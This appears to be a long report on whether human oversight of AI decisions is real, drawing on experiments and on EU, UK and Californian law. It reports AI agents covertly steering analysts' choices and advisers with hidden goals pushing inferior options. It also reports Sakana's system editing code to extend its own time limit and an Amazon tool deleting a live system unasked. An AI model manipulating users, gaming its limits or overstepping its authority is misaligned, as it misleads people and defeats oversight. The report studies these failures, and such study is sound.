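| Switching away from a side already taken | 53 | below 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the leaning made no difference. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05, and this one is not, so the effect on the final recommendation could be due to chance.

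The agent could still have had a large influence on the recommendation. An analyst who has estimated a benefit of 7 per cent has a strong reason to recommend the service, whatever the agent argues at the end. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, Herdagdelen and colleagues found that they could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations to expand or end the service from the agent's leanings on the analytical decisions alone, compared with 61 per cent by always guessing the more common answer. An agent may therefore be able to determine much of a recommendation by influencing what people measure and how, without persuading them of the recommendation itself.

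Analysts who had already taken a side weren't much better protected. When the agent disagreed with them, 60 per cent switched, according to 新智元.

### Whose reasons were they?

Afterwards, the analysts mostly remembered correctly what they had chosen, and just over half felt the final recommendation owed more to them than to the agent. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

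The other 85 per cent may have known that the agent had influenced them. People asked to justify a choice naturally give the reasons for it without saying who suggested them, and a good argument doesn't get worse because it came from software. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. But a manager who read the explanations would have had little idea how much the agent had contributed. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture.

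Experts can misjudge such influences even without AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students false asking prices for a property. The prices influenced the agents' valuations as much as the students', but the students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it.

The 86 per cent figure does not estimate how often experts follow AI at work, because the instructions made the agent argue harder for its favourite than it otherwise might have, the cooperative was fictional, and the result affected no real farmers. According to KIberblick, the researchers also registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration is a reason to be careful with the smaller effects, but it could hardly have produced the 72-point difference.

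Because neither option was wrong, the experiment measured the agent's influence rather than the analysts' errors. By the standard Hullman and colleagues set for such experiments, the results cannot show that the analysts decided badly. An analyst with no preference between two good methods may reasonably let the agent choose.

Another experiment did include worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult AI advisers about ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial decisions, 87 per cent of people whose adviser had only the hidden goal still called it helpful, as did 79 per cent of those whose adviser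 also used known persuasion techniques.

The agent in the cooperative experiment may also have improved the analysts' work. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 55 per cent of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time was also lower with the agent, at 65 minutes compared with 90. These percentages would fit six of 11 analysts and three of 50, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance. But the comparison wasn't randomised. The 11 recruits had chosen not to use the agent, and they may have differed from the others in skill or effort. The agent could well have prevented coding mistakes while also making most of the judgement calls, and an employer who counted only mistakes would not notice the second effect.

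### What would real oversight take?

Nicolai Foss, who studies the economics of organisations, used the experiment in a November 2026 essay, *The Illusion of "a Human in the Loop"?* According to Heil's summary, Foss argues that people can oversee an AI only if they have expertise, independent judgement and effective authority.

Experts know what would make a recommendation questionable. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) gives some evidence that expertise helps. Twenty professionals used the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, but they finished less of the test.

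In the cooperative experiment, by contrast, neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家. The experiment had only fifty participants, too few to rule out a modest benefit from either. The difference also makes sense because expertise helps people recognise invalid methods, while the cooperative's analysts were choosing between valid ones.

Independence means considering alternatives instead of starting from the AI's framing. Foss warns that someone who adopts the agent's assumptions before looking at the evidence may review the work conscientiously and still provide little scrutiny. Having people form their own view first doesn't always prevent this. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy the researchers lowered in steps from 90 per cent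 to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to 58 per cent. In the final block, those who had formed a view before seeing the AI's answer scored 52 per cent, while those who saw the answer first scored 65 per cent. Even when asked directly, only 37.5 per cent of the physicians said the AI had got worse.

This was one laboratory task, 38 per cent of the participants were still in training, and real systems rarely fail so abruptly. Asking people for their view first may still be useful because it leaves a record, so a bank can at least see when the software changed an officer's mind.

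Effective authority means having the time, the information and enough freedom from pressure to refuse. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) sets a similar test and adds contestability, which lets the person affected challenge the result. An officer with forty files to approve in a morning has formal authority, but she doesn't have time to read them all, so her expertise and independence are of little use.

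Foss also asks what several approvals are worth when they depend on the same AI. In simulations where the agent had no hidden leaning, it chose the same combination of analytical approaches in 91 per cent of 123 runs. Suppose analysts would otherwise split evenly on each of four unrelated choices. Two analysts working separately would agree on all four one time in 16. If both followed the same agent 86 per cent of the time on each choice, they would agree on all four about one time in three, without either having learned anything from the other. Similarly, if the loan officer, the branch manager and the head of credit all read a file through the same software, all three may sign the bakery's refusal on the basis of a single evaluation.

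### Can someone who only approves stay good at the job?

Foss's worry about expertise goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she pointed out that designers who distrust operators automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails. Operators then need more skill than on a normal day, because something has usually gone wrong. But their skills fade when they spend months watching the machine instead of running the plant.

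She also knows less about the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over in a hurry must act on very little information.

Watching is also hard in itself. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators write down the readings didn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge saw a deeper problem when a plant installed a computer because it made better decisions than the operator, then asked the operator to check it. She called this an impossible task, because the operator can't verify each decision and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

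The first people to monitor an automated system had learned the job by doing it, but Bainbridge warned that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Foss raises the same concern about junior analysts who routinely accept an AI's choice of method. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) raises it about a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors who had begun using AI found fewer growths without it than they had before, which fits this concern but can't prove that using AI caused the drop.

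Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them simulator practice. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. At the bank, the officer could decide a few applications every week without seeing the software's answer.

She also thought that making the computer fail more often just to keep operators alert would be a mistake, because they would stop trusting it. This is a problem for Yin and colleagues' proposal to plant wrong answers among the real ones. An officer who keeps finding planted errors may think the software is worse than it is and start overruling it when it is right. Telling officers afterwards which cases were tests would reduce the problem.

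Only some of this applies to desk jobs. A plant operator may have seconds to respond, while a loan officer usually has hours, and reading files is different from watching a dial. The loss of practice seems to be the problem that applies best to desk work.

### When an agent takes many steps

People delegate more than a single answer to AI agents. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) distinguishes delegating an action from delegating *discretion*, the judgement about how to carry out a task. Researchers may write in a scientific paper that they "removed outliers", but somebody had to decide which measurements were errors. If an agent did the analysis, the agent may have made that decision.

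The company Sakana AI built a system to automate research. When experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A user who looked only at the finished result might never have known.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the best evidence of what users still decide. The company used an AI classifier to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70 per cent of planning decisions, such as what to build and which approach to take, but only 20 per cent of decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than a hundred. The agent wrote about 2,400 words per turn, so a user who read everything in a typical session of four turns would read nearly 10,000 words.

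Users whom the classifier rated as experts set off about 12 actions per instruction, compared with five for novices. Their sessions also succeeded more often, which suggests that carelessness alone does not explain why they delegated more. Knowing the subject may let someone assign a longer task without losing track of it.

The 70 per cent figure describes who appeared to make the decisions. Choosing what to measure and how to compare farms would count as planning. If a user agrees to a method the agent argued for, a transcript may not show how much of the choice was hers, and the cooperative experiment suggests that her share could be rather small.

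Users also don't approve every step. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, an earlier study by Anthropic researchers, found that less experienced users ran roughly 20 per cent of their Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval, and that the share rose with experience. The longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that, across Anthropic's wider business, 80 per cent of agents' actions through software tools had some safeguard and 73 per cent had some form of human involvement.

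On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification in 16.4 per cent of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1 per cent, according to Cosmic. So the agent started most of these exchanges, which is helpful if it stops at the right moments. But an agent won't ask about an assumption it doesn't recognise as doubtful, and an approver, in Feng and colleagues' sense, may learn only about the issues the agent raises.

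Companies appear to be more cautious with some other agents. Tian's *A Data-Driven Explanation* cites a finding that 68 per cent of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

### Approving steps or approving plans

Requiring approval for every step is less safe than it sounds, because users sometimes tune out repeated requests, as Anthropic acknowledges. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of current agents impedes oversight and that long use weakens the abilities oversight requires. Their position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new measurements.

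Even an attentive user can approve a series of harmless-looking steps that add up to something she would have refused. Tech Policy Press' *When AI agents fail people ask the wrong question about why* notes that a record might show 47 approvals but not their combined effect. It describes a 13-hour outage at Amazon, where engineers had authorised a tool to help with coding, but nobody had authorised it to decide that deleting and recreating a live system was the right way to fix a problem.

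Anthropic addresses this with Plan Mode, in which Claude Code sets out everything it intends to do and the user edits or approves the whole plan before it starts. The user makes one decision instead of dozens, and it seems to be the one users care about most. However, the plan is also where an agent would propose a measure and a method, and the analysts followed the agent on this kind of choice 86 per cent of the time. A plan that listed the main alternatives and how each might change the result would better inform the user's decision. According to IT之家, Herdagdelen and colleagues similarly suggest that agents present the best case for both sides or ask for the user's position first.

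### How many agents can one person supervise?

There is no well-established number, and simple arithmetic shows why it would be hard to give one. If an agent runs for w minutes between checks and each check takes c minutes, one person can keep up with at most

(w + c) / c

agents, assuming that they never need her at the same time. With runs of 45 minutes and checks of 15, that is four agents. Suppose the agents improve and run for 90 minutes. If they also produce twice as much to check, each check takes 30 minutes and she can still supervise only four. If she keeps her checks to 15 minutes, she can supervise seven, but she examines half as much of each agent's work. A company that reports seven agents per employee may have better agents or shallower checks, and the number alone doesn't tell which.

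Supervision is taking up a growing part of the work at Anthropic, according to the company's report on its own staff, cited in Neely's *Human oversight wears out the overseer* (2026). The share of the staff's agent sessions spent on managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output rose from 10 to 22 per cent in six months. Neely rightly calls one company's internal data weak evidence for a general rule.

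Passi and Singh argue that users can't supervise agents alone. A pause button is useless to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. They want builders to make agents' work easier to inspect, and employers to give supervisors time, training and the power to act, because otherwise a supervisor's main function may be to take the blame.

### When is it right to defer?

Accepting a machine's answer isn't always a failure of oversight. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior is right to rubber-stamp a proposal, because her own choice would be worse. Foss also acknowledges that an AI may lead people to better assumptions or catch errors they would have missed.

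In *Humans Out of the Loop*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2026) argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they follow an AI's advice less when it would help them most. He thinks decision-makers who know this should commit in advance to deferring to the AI, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. The experiments in which people reduced the accuracy of a machine that outperformed them partly support this, because an officer who can't tell which of its recommendations to reject does better by rejecting none.

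Two hypothetical banks have officers who accept every software recommendation on loans under $10,000. The first bank compared the software with its officers on old applications, found that the software did better, and told customers that software decides small loans. It also monitors the default rate and will return the decisions to its officers if the rate rises. The second bank never made the comparison, and it tells applicants that an officer has considered their case when she simply signs whatever the software recommends. The two banks may make the same loans, but only the second bank's approval is a rubber stamp. At the first, someone judged whether the software should decide, using evidence that could have shown it should not, and the bank describes the process truthfully.

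Such a judgement needs an expiry date. Odysseus wanted to be untied once the ship had passed the Sirens, and the first bank's evidence may no longer apply after interest rates jump. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment had good reason to trust an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time, but most never reported that it had got worse. A bank that defers therefore can't count on its officers to notice when to stop deferring.

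A good track record also can't justify deference on every question. The first bank could count defaults, but nobody can count how often "yield per hectare" was the right measure of productivity. The right measure depends on whether the cooperative's members are short of land or money. An analyst can sensibly leave the code to an agent that makes fewer coding mistakes than she does. But if she sees that the choice of measure would change the recommendation, she can ask the board what it meant, because the board can judge that better than she or the agent can.

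## How does the law tell a human decision from an automated one?

A bank's decisions may count as automated under the law if its officers sign whatever its software recommends, even if the bank tells every applicant that an officer considered their case. In the EU and the UK, and soon in California, people have extra rights when software decides something important about them. A bank can avoid some of the duties these rights create by involving a person, so courts and regulators have had to work out how much that person must do.

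Privacy laws mainly protect people, not companies. Suppose the bakery's owner trades under their own name, so the loan application includes their personal income and debts.

### A credit score can be the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for lenders to avoid this rule by having an employee press the last button, which the word "solely" seems to allow.

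Lawyers usually call the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) the SCHUFA case, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. When she asked what SCHUFA knew, it disclosed her credit score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

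If SCHUFA was right, nobody had to explain the score to OQ, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court wanted to close this gap. Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a significant effect. The court held that "decision" is broad enough to cover the calculation of a score. SCHUFA had calculated the score automatically, and the effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Producing a score is therefore an automated decision in itself when the score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit.

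This is close to a test of real authority, because the court looked at what lenders did with the score and not only at their right to ignore it. However, the ruling gives no threshold. If banks refuse 97 of every 100 people with low scores, the agency is making automated decisions, but it is hard to say whether it is if they refuse 60. The agency's legal position depends on how often its customers refuse low scorers. A high refusal rate doesn't prove that loan officers are careless, because careful officers would also refuse most low scorers if the score were accurate.

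The case involved a separate agency, so it did not settle how the law treats a bank that writes its own scoring software. Such a bank can explain the score itself, which avoids the kind of gap that worried the court. But an officer who nearly always follows her employer's software might still be drawing "strongly" on it, as the court put it.

Lenders care about the answer because the CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. The prohibition doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. The safeguards include the rights to obtain human intervention, to give one's side and to contest the decision.

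In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The three cases would stay the same, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would help a bank that automates small loans while employing officers who could judge them. It would not change the meaning of "solely", so it would not solve the SCHUFA problem. The proposal belongs to a package on data and cybersecurity, separate from the AI Act amendments that Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026. The change to Article 22 was not part of that agreement and needs its own.

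### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

SCHUFA concerned a machine's output that one company sent to another. Dutch courts considered the case of a company that said its own staff had reviewed a machine's output.

Uber closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without speaking to the drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber claimed that members of its Risk team in Kraków had manually investigated each case after the software flagged possible fraud. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had failed to show that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after the first warning and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that the court therefore treated the decisions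 as solely automated.

Uber had to show that the reviewers had done something, and it couldn't. The court did not have to prove that they had been careless. A bank in Uber's position would want records showing which documents an officer opened, whom she called, and how often she changed the outcome, because a list of forty signatures would not be much use.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that worked on the case, traces the fine to a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Some had lost access temporarily for suspected fraud, and others temporarily or permanently for low ratings. This time the Dutch authority found no human intervention. It also treated temporary suspensions as significant decisions, because a driver who can't log in can't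 earn. Uber will appeal, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, which calls the fine the second-largest ever under the GDPR.

### What counts as meaningful involvement in the UK?

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, dates the new safeguards to 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, such as using personal data to predict whether someone will repay a loan.

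The UK is more permissive than the EU once a decision counts as automated, because it has no general prohibition on such decisions. Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, and those whose legal basis is a "recognised legitimate interest", a public-interest purpose approved in advance by law. For other significant decisions, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22D lets a minister specify, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful.

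The most detailed account of "meaningful" comes from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, the reviewer needs to:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
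- take account of the relevant data and factors.

An officer who signs forty recommendations in a morning without opening a file may have the required authority and training, but she fails the test because she doesn't assess the decisions or consider the data behind them. By contrast, the ICO accepts that a human makes the decision when a human resources manager reviews the data from an automatic clocking-in system before deciding to warn an employee about lateness.

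The ICO expects reviewers to meet these criteria every time. Spot checks are not enough, because nobody is involved in the decisions that go unchecked. If a bank officer opens only the one file in ten where the software often goes wrong, the other nine decisions are automated. The bank may still be able to use this routine, but it would owe those nine applicants the Article 22C safeguards.

A person must also be involved before the decision takes effect. Designing the software or typing in the data doesn't count. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) explains that *human-in-command* refers to people who determine only the general functioning of an AI. A head of credit who sets the bank's lending policy has that kind of command and may influence lending more than any officer, but is not involved in the decision about the bakery.

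The ICO's draft is harder to apply where it distinguishes a system that evaluates personal information from one that only applies a simple rule a human has set, such as a shop's system that rejects certain payment cards. In the second case, it treats the human as the decision-maker. A default-risk model clearly evaluates people. Robodebt's income averaging is less clear, because officials had chosen that rule too. If a regulator treated such a formula as a human decision, people would lack the safeguards where they badly needed them. The ICO would probably resist that reading, since its own examples of significant decisions include working out benefits and tax liabilities.

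The guidance was still not final on 13 November 2026, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed the regulator's products on automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to inconsistent implementation of meaningful involvement. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that, of the 30 employers the regulator heard from between March 2025 and January 2026, many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it.

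Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has since called for a stricter standard for reviewers in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026). Crick reports that the committee argued a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Independence is not among the ICO's five criteria, and it is difficult to achieve. The professional analysts in the farming experiment had time, training and authority but still mostly chose what the agent favoured.

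The committee also recommends an AI Bill, a new regulator and prior approval for high-risk systems. The government had two months to respond, but according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, it made no commitments by the deadline.

### Must an official find out whether the software works?

Article 22C does not cover a decision in which an official is meaningfully involved, however much the software influenced it. Huq argues that an older rule of English law can fill part of this gap for public authorities.

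The rule comes from a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council decided to keep its selective grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to help. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not found out whether the council could run a reasonable selection without their help.

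Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on AI needs information about the AI as well as about the case. Suppose a council gives grants to small businesses, and its software recommends refusing a bakery. Even if a grants officer studies the bakery's accounts carefully, the refusal could be unlawful if nobody at the council has ever asked whether the software works for food businesses. The same reasoning would apply to an agency that used averaged incomes to raise debts without checking how often the averages were misleading.

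However, courts do not apply the Tameside duty very strictly. In a 2014 case about reburying Richard III, the High Court explained that the authority chooses which inquiries to make. A court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. A council that had read the software company's own test report might therefore be safe, even if an independent test would have been much better.

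The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is demanding enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where it threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that the existing standard can become more demanding, because information about a system's reliability matters more as an authority relies on it more. Huq's solution is simpler, since it needs no new standard, but authorities would have little idea in advance how much testing will satisfy a judge. Huq is also arguing for extending the duty, rather than summarizing what courts have decided about AI. And the solution wouldn't help the baker against a private bank, because the duty applies to public authorities.

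### The AI Act regulates the system

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, whether the systems recommend decisions or make them (Article 14). The Act classes most software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

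None of this guarantees that a person will look at the bakery's application. A bank could let software decide every small loan and have a trained employee monitor the results. Article 14 requires something like a joint decision only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

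The automation bias requirement is unusual because it puts a psychological finding into law. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since warning students in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulations about two typical errors reduced only one of them.

These rules do not yet apply. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and education, and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as lifts and toys. The Act's list of areas that includes employment and education also includes credit assessment. The original date was 2 August 2026, and the institutions intended to adopt the delay formally before then. The Commission says the delay gives time to prepare technical standards.

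Regulators already use Article 14 of the AI Act to help interpret the GDPR. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), cites the article's aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The two laws still serve different purposes. The AI Act requires a bank to have competent overseers, while Article 22 of the GDPR determines whether the bank may leave a particular decision to software.

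### California lets people opt out

California's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. From 1 January 2027, businesses must comply if they use the technology for significant decisions, including those about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The state's privacy law exempts much of the data banks hold on household finances because a federal law covers it, but that federal law generally doesn't cover business loans, such as a loan to run a bakery.

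The rules apply to technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it because a business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These requirements are similar to the ICO's list, but shorter.

The legal consequences of automating a decision differ by jurisdiction. In the EU, a bank can automate a significant decision only if one of three exceptions applies, while in the UK it usually needs only safeguards. In California, it must tell people beforehand and let them opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. In the EU or California, the baker might therefore be able to insist on a human decision before the software refuses the loan, whereas the UK safeguards mainly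 help after a refusal.

An earlier draft of California's rules would also have covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for example by producing a score that a person used as a key factor. That test, which was similar to the one in SCHUFA, would have brought many AI-assisted decisions under the rules, including some in which the officer had read the whole file. The agency dropped it and adopted a test that depends on what the reviewer does.

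### The bakery's loan under each test

The table compares three loan refusals involving software. In the first, the software recommends refusal and an officer studies the file before she agrees. In the second, an officer signs the recommended refusal without reading the file. In the third, a website refuses the loan instantly.

| Test | Officer studies the file and agrees | Officer signs without reading | Website refuses instantly |
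|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The bank's refusal is not solely automated, but an outside agency's score may be a decision if low scores nearly always lead to refusal | Probably automated, as in the Uber appeal | Automated; the bank needs an exception |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Meaningful involvement, if she meets the ICO's draft criteria | Automated; safeguards apply | Automated; safeguards apply |
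| Tameside duty | None for a private bank; a council would have to make reasonable inquiries, arguably including some about the software | Same, and the council would also struggle to show that it had considered the case | Same, alongside the safeguards for automated decisions |
| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | She must be able to understand and override the output | Same duty; her signature doesn't show that oversight is effective | Someone must be able to monitor the system and step in |
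| California's rules (from January 2027) | Not covered, if she can interpret the output and change the result | Covered | Covered |

An arrangement in which the refusal goes out at five o'clock unless the officer objects doesn't always belong in the same place in the table. If she studies the bakery's file at three and decides to let the refusal go out, her review seems to satisfy the ICO's criteria. If she is busy with other files until six, the decision is automated. Because the same software with the same veto can produce both kinds of decision, the bank needs to record which kind each one was.

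The privacy tests can also give different results for a careful officer. Suppose she reads every file and refuses 97 of every 100 applicants to whom an outside agency gave a low score. Under the UK test, her reading makes her involvement meaningful. Under SCHUFA, the agency may still have made an automated decision about all 100, because the court looked at what usually follows from the score and not at how hard the officer thought. Both tests matter to the baker, because the UK test gets a person to read the file and SCHUFA provides a way to find out where the score came from.

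### Do these rules expect too much of people?

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules of this kind can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

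Green argues that the policies assume people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, while experiments suggest that they cannot do so reliably. Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes flawed or controversial systems look safe enough to use. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who checks each case, and when something goes wrong, it can blame that official instead of the managers who bought the software.

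Experiments on bail judges, radiologists and people who could overrule a more accurate machine give ample support for the first step. But unreliable oversight can still be useful. In Michigan, fraud findings that involved people seem to have been wrong about half as often as MiDAS's automated ones, though those cases may also have been easier. An accused person would probably have preferred even that flawed check to none.

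The second step is harder to test, because one would have to know which systems governments would have rejected if they could not have promised a human reviewer. But the law does give organisations a reason to make that promise. In the UK, a baker refused by software alone can make representations and contest the decision under Article 22C. If an officer reads the file, trusts a faulty score and agrees with it, her involvement is meaningful in law, so those particular safeguards no longer apply. If she rarely notices the software's mistakes, the baker has lost a right to challenge the decision and gained very little from her review.

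Green would require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one and to provide evidence that people can carry out the oversight it proposes. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Huq's version of the Tameside duty would do a little of this by making a public authority ask whether its software is reliable, but only when someone challenges a decision in court. The Joint Committee's call for prior approval of high-risk systems is closer to Green's proposal.

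Green's criticism has influenced people who run public services. LOTI's *Humans in the Loop*, written for London local government, cites his paper among the readings that raised doubts about relying on officers to check AI.

Another response is that a person can be there for reasons other than correcting errors. Crick summarises a 2023 paper by Rebecca Crootof and two colleagues, also called *Humans in the Loop*, which lists several other roles. A person may have to justify the decision, be accountable for it, slow the process down, or deal with the people it affects. An officer who never catches a scoring error might still explain the refusal to the baker and hear about a missing tax return. This weakens Green's objection to rules with those purposes. It does little to defend the ICO's criteria, which focus on whether the reviewer can change the outcome, or Article 14, whose stated purpose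 is to reduce risks.

Johann Laux, who later worked with Baum on the distinction between approval and veto, put more weight on the institution in a 2024 paper. On Crick's reading, whether oversight is substantive or ceremonial depends on the reviewer's competence, information and incentives, and on the organisation's capacity. Much of Green's evidence still stands on this view, but the conclusion is more hopeful. If officers fail because they have forty files and a target to meet, an employer can change the workload and the target, but better working conditions won't be enough if nobody can tell a good prediction from a bad one in a single case.

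In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that oversight research and the AI Act both focus too much on one person and one machine. Drawing on studies of radiology, policing, trading and law, Banks treats expertise as something professionals produce through dealings with others rather than carry into any job. On this view, effective oversight depends on the relationships that a system's users have with one another, with its developers and with the people it affects.

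A bank officer might learn from a colleague that the software undervalues businesses that earn most of their money at Christmas. She could then ask the baker for monthly accounts and tell the developers, who could check the training data. Banks worries that AI makes such conversations rarer, because a precise-looking score or a convincing text gives an impression of certainty. Professionals may then stop asking each other for advice and become less tolerant of criticism. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49 per cent more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that did so.

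This is an opinion essay, and it does not test whether better relationships lead people to catch more errors. The study of language models is about software that agrees with its user, which a default score does not do. There is also some evidence against a simple version of the idea, because working in pairs did not noticeably help the students in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulator. But those students had no developers to call, were not accountable to passengers, and shared a screen for an hour rather than working together for years.

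Neither Banks nor Green thinks that appointing a reviewer makes a system safe. Green wants evidence before anyone relies on human oversight, while Banks wants organisations to build the working relationships that might make it succeed. If Banks is right, a bank could meet all five of the ICO's criteria with one well-trained officer working alone and still get poor oversight.

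## How can one choose and test a division of authority?

A bank that wants its oversight to be effective as well as lawful has to find out which decisions its officers make better than its software. It can't learn this from an overall accuracy figure, because the officers may judge new bakeries better than the software does and all other applicants worse. The bank also has to consider how quickly applicants need an answer, how much harm a mistake does, and whether anyone can undo it.

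### Which features favour which mode?

Ivanov (2022), in *Automated decision-making*, argues that leaving people out of the loop best suits quick, frequent, standardised decisions in a well-defined context, where a mistake does little harm. Complex decisions with uncertain outcomes and serious ethical issues need a person in or on the loop. Ivanov would also have people make the decisions that require high transparency. That advice is more doubtful, because a bank can publish a scoring formula but not an officer's hunch. Ivanov argues from theory and doesn't test the advice. The table extends the same approach to all six modes.

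| Mode | Features that favour it | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Human decision | Few cases; the person knows a lot that no database holds | A large loan to a kind of business the bank has never financed |
| AI-assisted decision | Person and machine know different things; the person has time to read and learns how her overrides turn out | The bakery's loan, if the officer has visited the shop |
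| Supervised automation | Too many cases to approve one by one; problems show quickly; someone can stop or reverse the action | Payments that an officer can freeze |
| Joint decision | One kind of mistake is much worse than the other; delay is cheap | Loans above $100,000, where fraud would be very costly |
| Routing | The machine is better on some recognisable cases and people on others | Routine files to software, unusual ones to officers |
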